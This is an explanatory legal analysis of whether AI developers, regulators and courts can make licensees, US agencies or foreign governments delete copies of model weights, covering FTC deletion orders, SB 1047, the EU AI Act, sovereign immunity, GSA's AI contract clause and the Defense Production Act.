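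### Regulators that order companies to delete models

The FTC has gotten companies to delete models without a trial, because the companies agreed to it. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used some of its customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, announced in January 2021, gave the company 90 days to delete every model or algorithm it had developed even partly from its users' biometric data, and required it to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

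The order let Everalbum keep material that the law required it to preserve, but the company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and delete it within 30 days of that requirement ending. The FTC can demand further sworn reports on ten days' notice, and the order lasts at least 20 years.

The lawyers Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought the settlement was the first to require a company to delete both improperly used data and what it had built from that data. A 2019 FTC order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had also covered algorithms, but that company had not settled. The FTC has since used the remedy against WW (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete models they had developed from its customers' pictures.

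Everalbum's order binds the company, its staff, and others who knowingly act together with them. The company marketed its face recognition to businesses, police forces and the military, according to Sorenson, a Harvard law student writing in a law journal's online digest. The order probably would not bind a police force that already had the software and ran it independently. Rite Aid's order went further toward reaching outside holders, but a third party that ignored Rite Aid's letter would not necessarily have broken any law.

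To act against Birch, the FTC would need to accuse Birch itself of an unfair or deceptive practice. A broken promise to Alder would rarely be enough, because the FTC's main job is to protect consumers. Its deletion orders have targeted models built from data that companies had collected or used improperly. An order to delete a properly trained model because it turned out to be dangerous would be new, and Birch could fight it in court.

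The June 2026 export directive was faster than any FTC case, but the government sent it to the developer. Export rules also bind holders, so the government could presumably forbid Birch to give foreigners access or send the weights abroad, but Birch would still have its copy.

### Shutdown and recall laws

In 2024 California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the most expensive models, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises this as stopping the training of a model, the model itself, or all derivatives that the developer controls. The final text limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it did not cover a copy that only Birch could run. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), opponents misrepresented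 the scope of this "kill switch".

A separate part of the bill would have required companies that own large groups of computers to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. This would have applied to Amazon, which rents computers to Anthropic, but shutting down a customer's machines doesn't erase the weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California's later law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no shutdown requirement.

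Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, does reach licensees. It took effect in August 2026 and requires large providers of generative AI to build in hidden labels that identify AI-made images, video and audio. If a licensee modifies the system so that it can no longer add these labels, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, as Henderson and Lemley explain, and the licensee must then stop using the system. California's attorney general can sue a licensee that keeps using it. This ground for revocation is narrow, and the law does not require the licensee to delete the system.

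The European Union's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system broadly, as any measure aimed at getting the system returned to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A holder could therefore comply by disabling the system and still keep the file. Since August 2026 the Act has also allowed the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

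| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Must an outside holder delete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Be able to shut down what it controls | No |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider and its licensee | Revoke the licence and stop use | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The provider | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Not expressly |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | Any company in the supply chain, including the user | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | No, disabling is enough |
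| FTC consent orders | The company that settled | Delete the models | Only if it is the company that settled |

If the Commission demanded a recall, Alder would have to get Birch to cooperate. The Act doesn't give Alder a right to enter Birch's data centre, so Alder would need a contract that lets it withdraw the model when a regulator asks. Without that term, Alder could face a fine over a copy that Birch was entitled to keep.

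National authorities in Europe could act against Birch directly. If they find that an AI system is risky and breaks the Act's rules, they can order the companies responsible, which can include one that only uses the system, to correct, withdraw or recall it. An authority could therefore make Birch's European branch switch off a credit-scoring tool built on Alder's model. But the order would apply only to the tool, so Birch could keep the weights for other uses.

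## Whether the US government could be made to delete its copy

Suppose a federal agency, rather than the bank Birch, kept Alder's weights after its licence ended. Alder would have the same complaints, but under the rule of sovereign immunity, a court can hear a case against the United States, and grant a remedy, only where Congress has consented. An agency official can't waive this immunity by signing a contract, and judges read Congress's consent narrowly. Congress has consented to most of the claims Alder would bring, but generally only to paying money.

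### Contract claims

The Tucker Act of 1887 lets companies sue the United States over contracts, now in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can block an agency from awarding a contract unfairly, and when it awards money it can also issue a few kinds of orders, such as one to correct an employee's records. It has no general power to make the government do what it promised. Federal district courts can hear such claims only up to $10,000, far less than a frontier model would be worth.

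For most purchases of goods and services, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 would require Alder to first send a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. If the officer rejected it, Alder could appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. Neither the board nor the court could order the agency to delete its copy.

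Either could probably still declare who is right. The Tucker Act covers non-monetary disputes about "rights in tangible or intangible property" once the contracting officer has made a decision. Alder might obtain a ruling that the agency's licence has ended and that the contract requires the agency to delete the weights. Agencies usually act on such rulings, so this is probably the most useful thing Alder could win. If the contract had no return-or-destroy clause, the ruling might establish only that the agency may no longer use the model.

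Only a company with its own government contract can use this procedure, which rules out some developers. The Pentagon first got Claude through partners such as Palantir. For those copies, Anthropic would probably have to persuade the partner to bring the claim, and the partner might not want to sue its biggest customer.

A developer that contracts directly with the government may not be able to rely on the usual laws for contract disputes. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon's AI office was an "other transaction", a flexible type of deal that Congress exempted from most procurement law. The Contract Disputes Act generally doesn't cover these deals, and judges have disagreed about how far the Tucker Act applies to them.

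### Copyright and trade secrets

When the government infringes a copyright, the owner's only recourse is to sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims. U.S. Congress' *PL 86-726* (1960) created this rule, making the owner's "exclusive remedy" the recovery of "reasonable and entire compensation as damages". The current version, section 1498(b) of Title 28, uses the term "exclusive action" but keeps the limit to compensation. The section of the Copyright Act that allows injunctions is expressly subject to section 1498.

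If Alder charges $2 million a year for its model and the agency keeps running it for three years after the licence ends, Alder might recover about $6 million. The agency would in effect have bought a compulsory licence. Alder would first have to show that copyright protects its weights and that the agency copied them by running the model. An agency that only stored the file might owe nothing under this statute.

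Section 1498(b) also protects contractors that infringe copyright for the government with its "authorization or consent", according to the text published by the U.S. Copyright Office. Alder therefore couldn't avoid the rule by suing the cloud company that stores the agency's copy. It would have a better case if the company had acted for its own purposes. In a patent case under the same section, a federal appeals court protected a contractor because its contract specifications required the disputed method, according to the law firm newsletter *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*. The court would not have protected a contractor that chose the method independently. By the same reasoning, a host that kept Alder's model to improve its own products would probably lose its protection.

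The rule doesn't cover claims "arising in a foreign country", according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site. If the agency copied the weights onto a server at an American base in Germany, Alder might not even get the money, because American copyright law generally doesn't apply abroad.

Trade secret law gives Alder its best claim against Birch, but under 18 U.S.C. 1833 the federal statute creates no private right to sue over "any otherwise lawful activity" of a federal, state or local government body. Alder could argue that keeping a file after the licence has ended isn't lawful. The agency would reply that breaking a contract is a reason to pay damages but doesn't make the activity unlawful. Even if Alder won that point, it would have a harder problem, because the statute contains no clear consent to suits against the United States.

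The Constitution gives Alder another route to payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property that the government must pay for taking. But it held that an owner who can sue for compensation afterwards generally can't get an injunction to stop the taking.

### The best argument for an order

To get a deletion order, Alder would have to sue in an ordinary federal court rather than the Court of Federal Claims. It would sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets courts review the conduct of federal agencies. Since 1976 the APA has also waived the government's immunity from suits that seek "relief other than money damages". Alder wants a file erased, not money, so it seems to qualify.

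The waiver does not apply where another statute "expressly or impliedly forbids" the relief sought. Courts have long held that the Tucker Act impliedly forbids ordinary federal courts from ordering the government to perform a contract. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on a similar reading when it sent disputes over cancelled federal grants towards the Court of Federal Claims.

Alder therefore has to show that its claim isn't really about a contract. Its best precedent is the D.C. Circuit's 1982 decision in *Megapulse v. Lewis*. Megapulse had developed radio navigation equipment that it later supplied to the Coast Guard, and it sued to stop the Coast Guard from giving the company's technical data to competitors. The government argued that this was really a contract dispute. The court looked at the source of the company's rights and the relief it wanted. Megapulse claimed rights in technology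 that it said it owned before the contract, and it didn't ask for money or performance of the contract, so its case could go ahead in the ordinary court.

Alder also owned its weights before it dealt with the agency, so it could argue that it is only asking the agency to stop holding its property. The government would answer that it received the weights under a contract, so a judge can't decide whether it may keep them without deciding what the contract allowed. *Megapulse* helps Alder, because the court held that a contract issue in the case doesn't by itself turn the claim into a contract claim. But if the duty to delete comes only from a return-or-destroy clause, Alder is asking the agency to perform that clause, and *Megapulse* no longer helps. So a return-or-destroy clause, which would make Alder's case against Birch strongest, could get its case against the agency thrown out of the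 ordinary court.

Alder therefore needs some other law that makes keeping the copy illegal. Megapulse relied on the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute (separate from the trade secret law that Alder would use against Birch) that bars federal employees from disclosing companies' secrets without legal authority. An agency that keeps a file in its own data centre hasn't disclosed anything. Alder might persuade a judge to stop the agency from giving the weights to another contractor, but the agency would keep its own copy.

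Alder could argue more broadly that officials have no legal authority to keep property that belongs to someone else. This argument succeeded in *United States v. Lee* (1882), where the Supreme Court let Robert E. Lee's son reclaim the family's Arlington estate from the army officers who held it, because the government had no valid title. But in *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), the Court refused to stop an official from selling surplus coal that a company said it had already bought, because an official with the power to manage government property doesn't lose that power by making a mistake about a contract. The government would say the same of an agency with the power to buy and store software, and would add that Alder, unlike the Lees, can sue for compensation.

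The APA has two more limits. A court can compel an agency to act only if some law requires that specific action, so Alder would again have to name a law that requires deletion. Alder must also have "no other adequate remedy in a court", and the government would argue that damages are an adequate remedy.

Even if Alder got past all this, the judge would weigh the public interest before ordering anything. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court removed restrictions on the Navy's sonar training, giving great weight to officers' judgment of their needs. Alder would have better prospects against a civilian agency that had stopped using the model than against a military command that was still using it. Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic show that a court will set aside unlawful action by the Pentagon, but she left it free to choose its AI supplier, and nobody asked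 her to have a model erased.

### What federal software terms require

Federal agencies usually buy commercial software on the seller's ordinary licence, unless it conflicts with federal law or the agency's needs. If Alder's standard terms include a duty to delete, that duty can become part of the government's contract. For years, the standard federal clause for commercial software let agencies make backup copies and adapt the program regardless of the seller's licence, and it didn't require them to delete anything.

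The Pentagon's clause for software that isn't sold commercially contained one duty to destroy copies. An agency that passed a "restricted rights" program to another agency had to destroy all its own copies and notify the licensor. The drafters wanted to stop one licence from becoming two, and they didn't extend the duty to an agency whose licence had ended. A Claude or GPT model is more likely to count as a commercial product anyway.

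The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchases for much of the government. Since 2018, its terms for commercial sellers have barred a licensor from revoking or suspending an agency's rights on its own, except as the contract allows. A seller that thinks the agency is in breach has to bring a claim and keep performing in the meantime. The terms also rule out injunctions against the government unless a statute explicitly allows them.

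The government is now rewriting most of these rules, so the wording depends on the date of the contract. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* required its contracting officers to use new rules on patents, data and copyright from February 1, 2026. GSA also began changing its regulation that year, as Koses (2026) explained to GSA staff in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*.

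### The federal AI clause

On March 6, 2026, soon after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, GSA released a draft clause for AI contracts. In *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), lawyers at Burr & Forman connected the timing to the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic."

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies an "irrevocable", royalty-free licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". But the licence would have lasted only "for the duration of this contract", and the contractor would have kept ownership of the underlying model. "Irrevocable" meant the supplier couldn't withdraw the licence early. If Alder found a dangerous flaw four months into a one-year contract, the agency would still have had the right to use the system for the other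 eight.

The draft also barred the AI system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though it didn't require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. It would therefore have overridden a usage policy like Anthropic's, but a model trained to refuse certain requests could still have refused them.

GSA's draft clause required the contractor, when the contract ended, to securely delete government data and "Custom Developments" from all its systems, including copies, backups and derivatives, and to certify the deletion in writing. Custom Developments included versions of a model that the contractor had fine-tuned for the government. The draft put no matching duty on an agency that held the contractor's model, so an agency with its own copy of a fine-tuned version could have ended up with the only copy.

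The licence and a ban on foreign AI components were among the main targets of industry criticism (Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). GSA extended the comment deadline to April 3 and published a second draft on June 17. Its licence was still irrevocable, but lasted only for "the duration of the work" in a particular contract or order and covered only the purposes defined there. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) called the licence much improved but warned that other government contractors would automatically be able to use the model.

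More than 75 comments followed. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence (PSC (2026)). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will (2026)) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to other parts, including the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The published summaries of the comments include no request that agencies delete a supplier's weights. Most suppliers serve the government from their own or a cloud company's machines, so few would have had a reason to ask for this.

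GSA adopted the clause on September 28 as a class deviation, a change to its contracting rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the licence | Any lawful government purpose | The work defined in the contract or order | A licence to use the model |
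| Irrevocable? | Yes, during the contract | Yes, during the work | Not stated in the lawyers' summary |
| Government may suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor must delete custom versions | Yes | Not covered in the lawyers' summary | Yes, including fine-tuned weights |

The lawyers' summary in the last column is The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It adds that the contractor must document the deletion and can keep a custom version only if the contracting officer agrees in writing. Under the final clause, if a developer retires a model during a contract, the contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and must do its best to provide the replacement. This is workable if the developer hosts the model, but the notice doesn't remove weights that the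 agency has on its own machines.

A supplier might still rely on a deletion clause in its own commercial terms. GSA's clause overrides conflicting supplier terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a law firm's alert. If GSA's clause neither requires nor forbids deletion by agencies, a supplier could argue that there is no conflict. Alder would do better to write a duty to delete into each order, though if an agency ignored it, Alder would have only the usual remedies against the government.

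The clause applies only to purchases made through GSA, so it doesn't cover the 2025 agreements that the Pentagon's AI office signed directly with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### Could the government force a developer to supply the model?

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions. The 1950 Act lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and perform them before other work. Administrations have used it for ventilators and vaccine supplies. Hegseth used the supply chain designation instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act covers model weights.

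The government could reasonably argue that the Act applies. The Act covers services and "materials", which include products and related technical information. Anthropic already sold Claude to the Pentagon, so an order for more of it would look like an order for any other product. In 2023 the Biden administration used another part of the Act to make developers report who held the weights of powerful models and how those weights were protected, though requiring a report is a much smaller demand than requiring delivery of the weights.

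Anthropic could have objected that it didn't sell the product the Pentagon wanted. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic had always sold Claude with a usage policy, so it could have called that policy one of its established terms. The government would have replied that a supplier can't avoid the Act by writing its objections into its standard contract. Judges have decided few cases on this point, and a court could rule for either side.

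An order to change the model would be harder to defend than one forcing Anthropic to drop two contract terms, which would have left the weights unchanged. Retraining Claude to accept certain tasks would have required Anthropic's engineers to create something new. The government could call this a "service". Anthropic could answer that the Act gives priority to work a company already does, and that training a model to express particular judgments is speech, which the First Amendment bars the government from compelling. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, but have not settled whether that protects a trained model's behaviour.

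The original Act also let the president requisition property in return for compensation, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The president can still require companies to put the government's orders first, which could stop a developer from getting its weights back. If Alder's licence to the agency ran out and Alder demanded deletion, the president could order Alder to sign a new one. Alder would be paid, but the agency would keep its copy. This power also depends on Congress, because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

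### Checking storage that has held secrets

Even if the agency agreed to delete a copy on a classified network, or a court somehow ordered it to, Alder couldn't simply send an engineer to check. The engineer would need a security clearance and a specific reason to know the information on the system. The executive branch decides both, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have been very reluctant to overrule it on clearances.

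Alder can't have the disks either. Officials classify a storage device at the level of the most secret information it has held, and a disk from an analysis system may hold intelligence reports as well as the weights. The National Security Agency's rules for retiring such devices usually require physically destroying them. Solid-state drives, for example, have to be ground into pieces about two millimetres across. An agency that follows these rules destroys the weights more thoroughly than a company normally would, but it may not do so until the hardware wears out, years after the licence ends.

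In practice, Alder would have to accept a signed statement from cleared officials. Its value would depend on how they had searched. They could start with the hash of the file that Alder delivered and look for matching files on every system that had run the model. That search would miss a fine-tuned version or one compressed to run faster, because changing even one number changes the hash. Officials would also have to look for large files of the right type, check backups, and ask each contractor that had handled the model. A good statement would list the systems searched, the dates of the searches, and any copy the agency had kept and why.

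An official who knowingly lied in a sworn statement would commit a crime, but an honest official might not know about a copy in another secret programme. The judge could read classified evidence in private, which would help if Alder had some reason to doubt the statement. If the government claimed the evidence was a state secret, the case might stop. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court found that secrecy prevented a fair decision on one defence and left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. A similar ruling in Alder's case would leave the agency with the weights.

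Alder could get more by bargaining before delivery. It could ask the agency to record every copy, to keep the model on storage separate from intelligence data, and to encrypt it with a key that the agency would destroy at the end. Alder would still have no access to the network under these terms, but the officials who later signed the statement would have much less to search.

### Foreign governments

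An American court has somewhat more power over a foreign government that buys a model than over the US government. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a foreign state loses its immunity in many disputes over commercial activity. The Supreme Court explained in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992) that even a contract to buy bullets for an army is commercial, because private companies buy bullets too. A judge could in principle order a foreign ministry to erase a model it had licensed from Alder. Enforcing the order would be harder, since the Act protects military property from seizure and the disks would be in the other country.

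The buyer's own courts may not offer a better remedy. In Britain, courts generally can't issue injunctions against the Crown in private-law disputes, including contract cases, but can declare what its obligations are. A developer can ask a foreign government to consent in writing to arbitration and to an order for deletion, and that consent is easier to get before the sale than after. The developer can also use technical limits, such as a key that expires. The US government may also be able to help by attaching conditions to an export licence or refusing one for the next model, but it would do so for its own reasons, which the developer might not share.
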